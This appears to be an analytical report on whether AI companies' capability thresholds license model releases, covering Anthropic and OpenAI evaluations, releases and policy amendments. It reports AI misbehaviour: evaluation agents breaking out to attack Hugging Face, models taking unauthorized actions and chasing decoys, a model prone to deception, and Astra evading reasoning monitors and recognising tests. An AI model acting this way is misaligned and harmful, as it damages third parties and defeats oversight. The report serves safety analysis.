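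Anthropic still exempts some models from part of this assessment, as it did under its 2025 policy. It may skip uplift trials for a model that is no more capable than its best existing one. For Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the finding on automated AI research relied on Anthropic's earlier judgment that a more capable model was below that threshold. A weaker model is unlikely to cross a threshold that a stronger one did not, but if the finding for the stronger model was wrong, any later finding that relies on it may be wrong too.

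### One missing step is enough

Anthropic uses rule-out evaluations, which are meant to show that a model is below a threshold, and rule-in evaluations, which are meant to show that it has crossed one. A model can be ruled out by failing the first kind, because failure means it lacks the capability. Ruling a model in requires consistent success on harder and more realistic tasks. On the long virology tasks for Opus 4, for example, a score under 50 percent counted toward ruling the model out, a score over 80 percent counted toward ruling it in, and a score in between called for more testing. Most of Anthropic's evaluations were rule-out evaluations, partly because rule-in evaluations are much harder to run.

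Concluding that a model has crossed the threshold also takes much more evidence than concluding that it has not. The threshold describes a whole attack, so a developer needs evidence for nearly every stage, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, to show that a model has crossed it. To show that it has not, the developer needs only one stage where the model falls short. Some of the evidence for crossing is also impossible to collect, because Anthropic cannot build the weapons that its test teams design and so never learns whether they would work. This pushes the conclusion toward "not crossed" even when everyone involved is honest.

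The same thing happens with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which a model can cross by fully replacing the company's research staff. The benchmarks are now too easy for Mythos 5 and other recent models, so Anthropic relies heavily on its employees' experience. From 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5, it collected mistakes that a competent researcher would not make. In 41 of them, the model had stated an unchecked guess as fact. These examples are good evidence that the model can't replace the whole research staff. But a model could make such mistakes and still speed up research a great deal, so Anthropic has to check separately for a dramatic acceleration.

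There is a good argument for judging a model to be below a threshold if it fails at one step, because a real attacker has to complete every step. A novice who gets excellent advice on design may still fail at production. But the argument holds only if the attacker can't get the missing help elsewhere, from a hired specialist, other software or next year's model. It is also stronger for novices than for a state laboratory, whose own biologists can correct the model's mistakes.

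It also assumes that the tests are right about the missing step. Suppose a model can help with all five stages of an attack, and the test for each stage has a 93 percent chance of detecting this. If the tests err independently, there is about a 30 percent chance that at least one will wrongly show a gap, which is enough to clear the model. If each test is 83 percent reliable, that chance is about 60 percent, so the overall check can be poor even when each test is fairly good.

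### What a negative result is worth

We can use these miss rates to calculate how much a rule-out finding should reassure anyone. All the numbers here are illustrative, since no company has published real ones.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 have the dangerous capability, so the chance that a given model has it is 20 percent before testing. The tests miss 30 percent of the dangerous models, so 60 of them test negative. The tests also give a false alarm for 5 percent of the 800 harmless models, so the other 760 test negative. Of the 820 models that test negative, 60, or about 7 percent, are dangerous. If the tests miss 60 percent of the dangerous models instead, 120 of the 880 models that test negative, or about 14 percent, are dangerous.

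| Chance of the capability before testing | Miss rate | Chance that remains after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 7% |
| 20% | 60% | 14% |
| 50% | 30% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 39% |

The negative result in every row is evidence that the model lacks the capability, but it becomes less reassuring as models improve. The same test that left a 7 percent chance that last year's model had the capability leaves a 24 percent chance for a model that was as likely as not to have it before testing.

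More tests help only if they fail for different reasons. In the first row, a second, independent test with the same error rates would reduce the remaining chance from 7 percent to about 2 percent. A second test with the same blind spot, such as another written exam that leaves out laboratory skill, would barely change it. Whether 2 or 7 percent is low enough depends on how bad the outcome would be, and none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded had set a limit for that.

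### Treating an uncertain model as dangerous

Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with the burden-of-proof problem by requiring the stronger safeguards whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold.

Claude Opus 4 is the clearest example. In addition to the uplift trial's results, Deloitte's red teamers reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon, and some outside partners told Anthropic that the model performed in a qualitatively different way from any they had tested. But the model did poorly in other key areas. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger ASL-3 Standard but had not determined that the model required it. The company released Opus 4 with classifiers that block help with biological weapons and with tighter security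 for the model's weights, and said it might remove these measures if later tests put the model below the threshold.

Anthropic applied the extra safeguards to Opus 4 because it was not sure that the model was below the threshold. It released Sonnet 4 at the same time under the older, weaker standard because it was confident that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. The rule-out finding therefore exempted Sonnet 4 from the extra safeguards, as we would expect if the license claim were true.

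After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need, so the test results were not the only reason for Opus 4's safeguards. Anthropic still had to judge whether Opus 4 was below the next threshold, which concerned help to state weapons programs. It called the model "still far" from that level but admitted that its work on those threats was preliminary.

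Ho and Berg considered the precaution largely justified, because the tests did not settle whether Opus 4 could help amateurs build weapons. More than nine months later, after an expensive randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so waiting for such evidence would have left the model without these safeguards all that time.

### Claude Mythos 5

By 2026 Anthropic had divided this risk into two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a *new* weapon of this kind. Applying the counter-rule again, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the first threshold, though it was not fully confident that the model had. It judged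 the model to be below the second, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

The strongest evidence on the other side came from an exercise about protecting crops from an engineered disease, a harmless task that needs similar skills. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to write a complete plan with the help of Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three nonspecialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, six teams is a very small sample, and no team worked without the model, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate.

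Anthropic gave two main reasons for its finding. The model rarely produced truly new ideas, and its strategic judgment was poor. It carried out plans even after identifying flaws in them, and it did not account for how errors would add up over a long project. In a separate exercise, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test results because AI tends to do worse in real work than in tests. Its evidence for this comes mostly from software engineering, but it believes the same is true in biology.

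The finding is defensible on the wording of the threshold, which a model crosses only if it can *replace* a top specialist. But Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. Helping such experts succeed is dangerous whether or not the model can replace them. Anthropic rated the resulting risk of catastrophe as low, but higher than for any previous model and very uncertain.

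Anthropic did not treat the rule-out finding as permission to release the model without further safeguards. It released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and gave the public Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but additional classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company intentionally launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked". Anthropic wrote that it had favored broad and robust classifiers over precise ones so that it could launch the model sooner.

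Anthropic was free to decide otherwise, however. It described Mythos 5 as "near the border" of the second threshold, and such a model would have had trouble passing the 2025 test of being sufficiently far below it. But Anthropic had since reworded its thresholds and policy, so the new biology safeguards depended on its own concern about the model. Intermediate warning levels, one proposed remedy, would have fixed the response in advance. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below the second threshold and gave it the same additional safeguards.

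### Pressure to find models below the threshold

Anthropic could make a cautious finding about Opus 4 without much disruption because the ASL-3 safeguards were nearly ready, and it expected the classifiers to add only moderate computing costs and block a few legitimate questions. A cautious finding at the higher thresholds could have stopped the company's work.

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, said in February 2026 that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He saw no realistic way to build the protections required at the higher thresholds in time, so declaring that a model had crossed one would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own, which he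 thought could have been extremely damaging to the company. He had felt the pressure himself, but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky's account is unusually direct, since companies rarely admit that commercial consequences put pressure on their safety findings. He was also arguing for a new policy with fewer automatic consequences, and the account supports that argument. His statement that no bad calls resulted is harder to rely on, because people under pressure have difficulty noticing how it affects their judgment. But others describe the same incentive. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, lists it among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy, and Ho and Berg suggest that AI companies in general have a reason to test or report too little.

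When a model above the threshold means a pause and one below it means business as usual, a company benefits greatly from finding that its model is below, and its own employees make that decision. A stricter consequence can therefore make the finding less trustworthy. The burden-of-proof problem makes this worse, because someone who wants to find a model below the threshold only has to point to one weakness, and every model so far has had several.

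Outsiders can check a company's work if the company lets them see enough of it. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material. In its original review, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, but it did not find that the risk was high. METR later tested Mythos 5, and according to Anthropic the results were consistent with the finding that this model was below the threshold for automated research.

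Using only public evidence, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model was probably below the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. But it called it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's abilities in those areas, even though the company had given outsiders a version of the same model to test for other risks. The reviewers wanted an outside body with access to all the private data to assess every major release, including Mythos 5.1.

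## What companies have released, restricted and held back

If capability thresholds fully licensed deployment, companies would release models below them with little further scrutiny, and would restrict or hold back only models that had crossed one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions between April 2025 and November 2026 partly fit the first prediction but fit the second rather badly. However, the public record overrepresents restrictions, because uneventful releases of weaker models usually get less news coverage than restrictions on famous ones.

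### Releases with less scrutiny

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The next day it published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which covers any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed, and gives frontier models as the main example. GPT-4.1's exemption from a system card therefore did not depend on its falling below a capability threshold. OpenAI published no test results showing that the model was below the High level, because it had placed GPT-4.1 outside the group for which it publishes such results.

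The decision is easy to defend for this model, since OpenAI released the stronger o3, with a system card, two days later. But "frontier" is less precise than any of the thresholds, and OpenAI alone decides what it covers. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, but there is no sign that it was relying on a threshold.

OpenAI took a related shortcut in June 2025, when it released o3-pro without its own system card because it ran on the same underlying model as o3. However, o3-pro spends more computation on each answer, which can raise test scores. Two months later, OpenAI did run its biology tests on the "pro" version of GPT-5, citing the model's closeness to the High threshold as one reason.

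Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model's automated tests stay below their warning levels, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and "recommend no further action". If a model did not cross the High threshold, smaller or specialized versions of it ordinarily need no additional safety measures either. In the introduction, OpenAI comes close to saying that falling below the thresholds licenses deployment. It wrote that, up to that point, "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy, at least in the areas the framework tracks.

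The clearest example from 2026 is OpenAI's release of two of its cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, 19 days after its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. An appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates both models High in cybersecurity, one level below Astra's Critical rating, and High in biology and chemistry. "Based on that assessment", OpenAI gave them the safeguards it had already built for GPT-5.6.

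OpenAI tested these two models for medical accuracy, protection of minors, made-up facts, resistance to manipulation and unauthorized behavior, and published the results, including some bad ones. GPT-6 Sol scored 3.8 points lower than its predecessor on HealthBench, a test of health advice, apparently because its answers were much shorter. A Critical rating would have brought stronger safeguards, but the framework attaches no consequence to a lower HealthBench score.

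A lower rating doesn't mean better behavior, either. In one test, OpenAI let its models come across a message board where other AI agents seemed to be talking. GPT-6 Sol took the unauthorized action that the testers were watching for in 11 percent of the runs in which it found the board. Astra, which is better at hacking than Sol, never took it. Luna, the weakest of the three, didn't either, so misbehavior in this test didn't simply rise or fall with capability.

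### Restraint that no threshold required

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Those organizations used it to secure their own software. Anthropic's policy did not require the restriction, because the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks as a category that February but kept testing for the ability, without committing to act on the results.

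If thresholds fully licensed the deployment of models below them, a danger with no threshold would be the easiest to ignore. Anthropic noticed such a danger and gave up a general release. This is the strongest case in the record against the idea that companies stop thinking about safety once they satisfy their own rules. But the restriction rested on Anthropic's judgment, and the company could have lifted it the next day without breaking its policy.

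A restriction like this also shows how little a capability threshold captures about a release. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from each type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. They then multiply the harm that occurs with AI by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. Public access through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) has a factor of 1, vetted access has a lower one, and publishing the weights can push the factor above 1. If vetted access reduces exposure to a fifth, the expected harm with AI also falls to a fifth, but the model's capability doesn't change, and neither does its position relative to any capability threshold. The factors are the researchers' illustrative guesses, but the calculation explains why a company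 might restrict a model instead of releasing it to everyone or shelving it.

Outside pressure can have the same effect. OpenAI planned to make its GPT-5.6 models generally available, with safeguards built for use at scale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), it instead began in June with a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to. That request, not the models' High rating, delayed general availability by some weeks.

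In September 2026 OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed what a task allowed. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) traces the decision to concerns the company's own researchers raised.

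OpenAI may have been applying a threshold's requirements when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, even though it has no capability threshold for deception. The model's immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. If GPT-6.1 Astra had similar hacking abilities, the framework required OpenAI to guard against harm that the model might do on its own initiative, and good alignment is one of the protections the framework lists. The case is therefore weaker evidence against the license claim than Mythos Preview is.

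Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but finds it worrying that a private company makes such decisions alone. The same worry applies to Anthropic, which in November 2026 paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A new model's test results alone would not end the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that month, Anthropic's chief executive rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for going slowly enough to be safe (Amodei, 2026).

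None of these models was clearly below every threshold its developer had set. By 2026 the leading models had mostly crossed at least one, often in biology. We therefore have very few chances to observe the most informative case, a company with a worrying model that has crossed no threshold.

### Releases above a threshold

Crossing a threshold has seldom kept a model off the market for long, partly because companies prepare in advance. In December 2025, OpenAI was already assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk, Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *OpenAI*. Two months later, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

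A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments with that release, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before the company uses a model with High cybersecurity capability on a large scale internally. But the framework's adjacent description of the risk refers to hacking ability "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods. A company can read this as exempting models that can't work alone for long periods. Vague wording can therefore leave a developer with much of the same freedom above a threshold as below it.

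#### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the best test case for what a company does at its highest threshold. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

The 2025 version of the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in 2025, and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

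On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The same day, it paused only those internal activities with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as the slowdown that the framework required. A slowdown is milder than a halt, but OpenAI could defend it on the grounds that it had not yet concluded that the model *was* Critical and that it was specifying the missing controls as it went along.

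Eleven days later OpenAI still described the revision of the framework as future work. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and announced that the company's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. A company that sets the standard while a finished model is waiting will be tempted to choose one that its safeguards already meet. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did so, but outsiders had no earlier standard to compare the safeguards with.

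To rate Astra, OpenAI's experts had it attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system's core within 12 hours. The outside firm Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 hardest realistic challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

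A company determined to stay below the Critical threshold could have used Irregular's finding to argue its case. OpenAI didn't, perhaps partly because crossing the threshold had modest consequences. Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic concerned thresholds that might have stopped the company's work. A rating is much easier to accept when it only requires a few weeks and more computing power and annoys some customers.

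#### What OpenAI added before release

OpenAI gave vetted defenders more access to Astra's hacking skills than ordinary users. With ordinary access, the model completed 2.4 percent of tasks that required writing a demonstration attack for a software flaw, compared with 92 percent through Daybreak Blue, the program for vetted defenders. OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and it made the model refuse more requests from accounts that looked risky. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations had Astra immediately and that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days.

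OpenAI also made the model harder to jailbreak. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Four outside firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found some new jailbreaks, which it tried to fix before release.

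The other main addition was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and its actions, and can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that such checks could interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the monitor. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to. The monitor also runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor steps in. OpenAI says Astra is much less inclined to misbehave, but concedes that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what tests of its behavior can show.

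In November, OpenAI released another model it rated Critical for cybersecurity, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day after that model's system card, OpenAI arranges its controls by stage, and no longer only by a model's capability: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

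The table sets out the main decisions. It leaves out Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos 5, for which Anthropic added safeguards because of biological risks.

| Model or decision | Position relative to thresholds | What the company did | Fit with the license claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | OpenAI considered it non-frontier | Release without a system card | Good, though the exemption came before any threshold |
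| o3-pro, June 2025 | OpenAI relied on its work on o3 | Release without its own card | Partial |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High for cybersecurity | Release, with a dispute over safeguards | Little bearing on models below a threshold |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No cyber threshold existed | Access for selected organizations | Poor |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | High for cybersecurity and biology | Limited preview at the government's request | Poor, since the threshold did not require the delay |
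| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical for cybersecurity | Release with stronger safeguards | Little bearing on models below a threshold |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | High, but below Critical | Release with existing safeguards | Good |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Predecessor was Critical for cybersecurity | Cancellation of the planned release | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Critical for cybersecurity | Release | Little bearing on models below a threshold |
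| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | Pause not tied to a threshold | No general release until filters improve | Poor |

The cases that fit well with the view that thresholds license deployment below them all involve models weaker than one the same company had released or was about to release. A company has the best reason to be relaxed about such models, so these cases don't show that it would be equally relaxed about a new flagship model just below a threshold.

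### The Hugging Face break-in and internal use

The most serious incident of 2026 involved models that OpenAI had not deployed. In July it was running AI agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents broke out of the evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) describes the models as having planned and carried out the attack autonomously. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. California later sued OpenAI over the attack.

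OpenAI's public statements suggest that the agents were at the High level for cybersecurity, one below Critical. It has said that Astra was the first model it designated Critical, that Astra took no part in the attack, and that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. However, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) refers to an unreleased model, which might not have had a formal rating yet because the framework requires the standard set of tests only before deployment.

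The framework covers important agents that OpenAI deploys only among its own staff, if they are substantially more capable than what came before. A model rated High needs security controls during development, and one rated High for cybersecurity also needs protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. But the framework requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, and full safeguards during development only at the Critical level. An evaluation run of a High model could easily fall under neither of these last two requirements.

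Testing widens the gap because the framework has OpenAI test a version that almost never refuses requests and has fewer protections than any version customers would get. Based on tests it ran after the break-in, OpenAI believes the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented it.

OpenAI later recreated the situation as a test, placing decoy targets around some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI had allowed the release of models like Sol with safeguards, which may well have been reasonable, but the same abilities were dangerous in its own laboratory before the deployment rules applied.

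OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every training and test run in which models used tools. It now does so for all models at least as capable as Sol during evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). For Astra, it monitors all tool use. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the run. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

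"At least as capable as Sol" works as a new internal threshold, well below Critical. OpenAI had to add it after the accident because its published thresholds mostly covered the risks of releasing a model.

### Testing time and release speed

The best-known evidence that testing has become shorter is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models. Some testers had less than a week for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

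The timing is consistent with the claim that thresholds license the deployment of models below them. OpenAI finished testing GPT-4 before it published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and the short tests came after. Checking whether a model has crossed a few defined thresholds should take less time than an open-ended search for dangers. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI writes that it needs evaluations that work for a "faster cadence of model deployment". It relies mainly on automated tests and uses slower expert studies only when the advisory group wants more evidence.

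But OpenAI attributes its more frequent releases to advances in reasoning, which let it improve models with less new training. Rivals were also releasing strong models more often than in 2023, and each week OpenAI spent testing gave them a week's advantage. Automation would have shortened the tests even if OpenAI had never published a threshold. Any one of these changes could explain much of the drop in testing time from months to days.

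OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say so publicly, remain more protective than that developer, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A release that appears to result from a threshold could therefore be a response to a competitor's release.

OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 June, 3 September and 17 November 2026, 69 and 75 days apart. Astra's Critical rating had no obvious effect on this pace, although a canceled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, would have come between the last two. OpenAI reports that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, but we can't tell from the dates how quickly it would have released models without them.

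Even the delay to Astra has two causes. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, before it suspected that the model was Critical. It held back its largest training run for longer, until 28 August, while it raised its standards in response to both events. The 27 days between the first warning and the release therefore can't be attributed solely to crossing a threshold, and part of that time would have gone into preparing the launch anyway.

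A better comparison would measure testing times for models from the same company in the same months, some expected to be well below a threshold and others close to it. If thresholds speed up deployment, the models expected to be well below should finish testing faster, even after allowing for differences in size and novelty. This would require the start and end dates of each model's testing, but system cards typically give only the publication date.

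## How thresholds are set, moved and avoided

AI companies write their own thresholds, so a developer with a model near one can rewrite it. The developer can also limit the model's capabilities slightly, or test it less thoroughly, to avoid the costs of crossing the threshold. All three make more models count as below the threshold, but only limiting a model's capabilities makes the model itself any safer.

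### Why a sudden jump in duties invites avoidance

Suppose we could measure capability on a single scale, and that crossing a threshold T imposes a burden K on the developer in safeguards and delay. The developer can avoid this burden by keeping the model below T or by making it appear to be below. Small adjustments are easier than large ones, so let the burden of moving a model down by a distance d be a·d², where a is higher when avoidance is harder. The developer is better off avoiding the threshold whenever a·d² is less than K, so models that would otherwise land less than d* = √(K/a) above T end up below it.

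With K = 9 and a = 1, d* is 3 units. The table shows the developer's choices if the duties apply all at once, and if they rise by 1 for each unit above T, up to 9.

| Distance above T | Cost of getting below T | Cost of complying, sudden jump | Cost of complying, gradual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 4 |

With a sudden jump, the developer avoids the threshold at distances 1 and 2, is indifferent at 3, and complies at 4. This leaves a gap just above T and a cluster of models just below it. Economists call this bunching and have measured it in other industries.

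If duties rise gradually with capability, moving a model down by d saves d and costs d², so the net saving is greatest at half a unit. No developer would move a model further than that, compared with up to 3 units before. More developers now have a reason to move a model down slightly, because the incentive applies wherever duties are rising, but each model is still subject to nearly all the duties for its level of capability.

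The range of avoidance, d*, also grows with K and shrinks with a. If K rises from 9 to 36, d* doubles to 6. It also doubles if a falls from 1 to 1/4, which is roughly what happens when a threshold is vague or its tests are easy to pass or fail at will. The range is therefore widest when a loosely defined threshold carries severe consequences.

The formula is a simplification, since capability isn't a single number and developers are often unsure how capable their own models are. A leading company would also lose customers by making a model truly weaker, so *a* is high for that kind of avoidance. It is much lower for making a model only look weaker. If leading companies avoid thresholds at all, we should expect to see it mostly in tests and wording.

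An AI company can also do two things that a regulated firm usually can't. It can raise the threshold T, which moves models below it without changing them, or it can lower K by weakening the safeguards that crossing requires. Lowering K gives the company less reason to deny that a model has crossed, so it can lead to more honest findings as well as weaker protection.

Some frameworks make the increase in duties at a threshold more gradual. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could limit further training of a model just below a threshold until stronger safeguards were ready. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some measures before a model reaches one of its thresholds, and in April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains. An extra level splits one large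 increase into two smaller ones, as long as it brings duties of its own.

### Thresholds that are hard to cross

The simplest way to keep models below a threshold is to write it so high, or so vaguely, that nothing clearly crosses it. Anterola and colleagues consider the companies' thresholds ad hoc and poorly justified, and note that companies often check them with private tests that outsiders can't repeat. A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, for instance, if it gives "sufficient uplift" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Neither "sufficient" nor "severe" is given a number, so someone has to decide what each means.

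OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much harm would result. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. They worry about a race to the bottom, in which one company's weaker or less checkable threshold pressures the others to match it.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or badly injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Laws in California and New York set a far lower bar for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles lesser harms elsewhere. That division is sensible, but it means a model could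 be below every OpenAI threshold and still enable a disaster that counts as catastrophic under those state laws.

A model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and can keep this up for several months. A company relying on this wording would learn only after months of extremely fast progress that its model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI also includes an earlier sign, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but doesn't define "superhuman".

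The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks, and objects that OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be in its safeguards. The cyber thresholds have since proved reachable, as OpenAI has rated several models High for cybersecurity and confirmed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. The thresholds that leading models have not crossed mostly concern automated research and new kinds of weapons, which are also the hardest to measure.

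Vague wording can come from honest ignorance. After more than two years of using thresholds, Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Long studies, such as its laboratory trial on biological risk, did not remove the ambiguity, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and several of the changes favored the company.

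#### Early changes

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a threshold that automatically required stronger safeguards. Reaching that level would instead lead to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold before it understood the threats well, and no longer believed that such abilities, at the levels it first considered, required the ASL-3 Standard.

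The same version lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic, which had just missed the shorter deadline by three days, said that rushing tests made them worse. The new version also dropped a rule requiring a sixfold safety margin between a model and a threshold. Anthropic had found that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish that margin, and said that nobody could yet calculate one reliably. Anthropic itself published both the missed deadline and the problem with its tests.

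These changes gave Anthropic more leeway, but it also had to justify more. Under the first policy, it ran tests it had specified in advance. From October 2024, it had to make a positive case that each fully assessed model was far enough below the thresholds. A company trying to game its rules would be unlikely to add that requirement or to publicize its own breaches, as Anthropic did.

In March 2025, Anthropic gave up a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below, saying that thresholds don't come in neat levels. Version 2.1 of its policy described the next thresholds, including substantial help to state weapons programs, but left the details of the matching ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update", so nobody could yet work out what crossing those thresholds would require of the company.

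#### The insider exclusion of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. The ASL-3 Standard requires Anthropic to protect a model's weights from theft, and it had explicitly excluded only theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version also excluded theft by any "sophisticated" insider, a group that includes the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights.

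Anthropic argued that these employees added little to the danger. It said the biological threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Only a "relatively small number" of employees might be able to steal the weights. For automated AI research, the main threat was sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't depend on theft.

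The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single thief could post the weights online and give many people an unguarded model. The timing also looks bad, since Anthropic relaxed the standard just before having to meet it. We would need to know whether Anthropic could have met the older version by launch day. If it couldn't, the amendment spared it from using interim measures or restricting the model.

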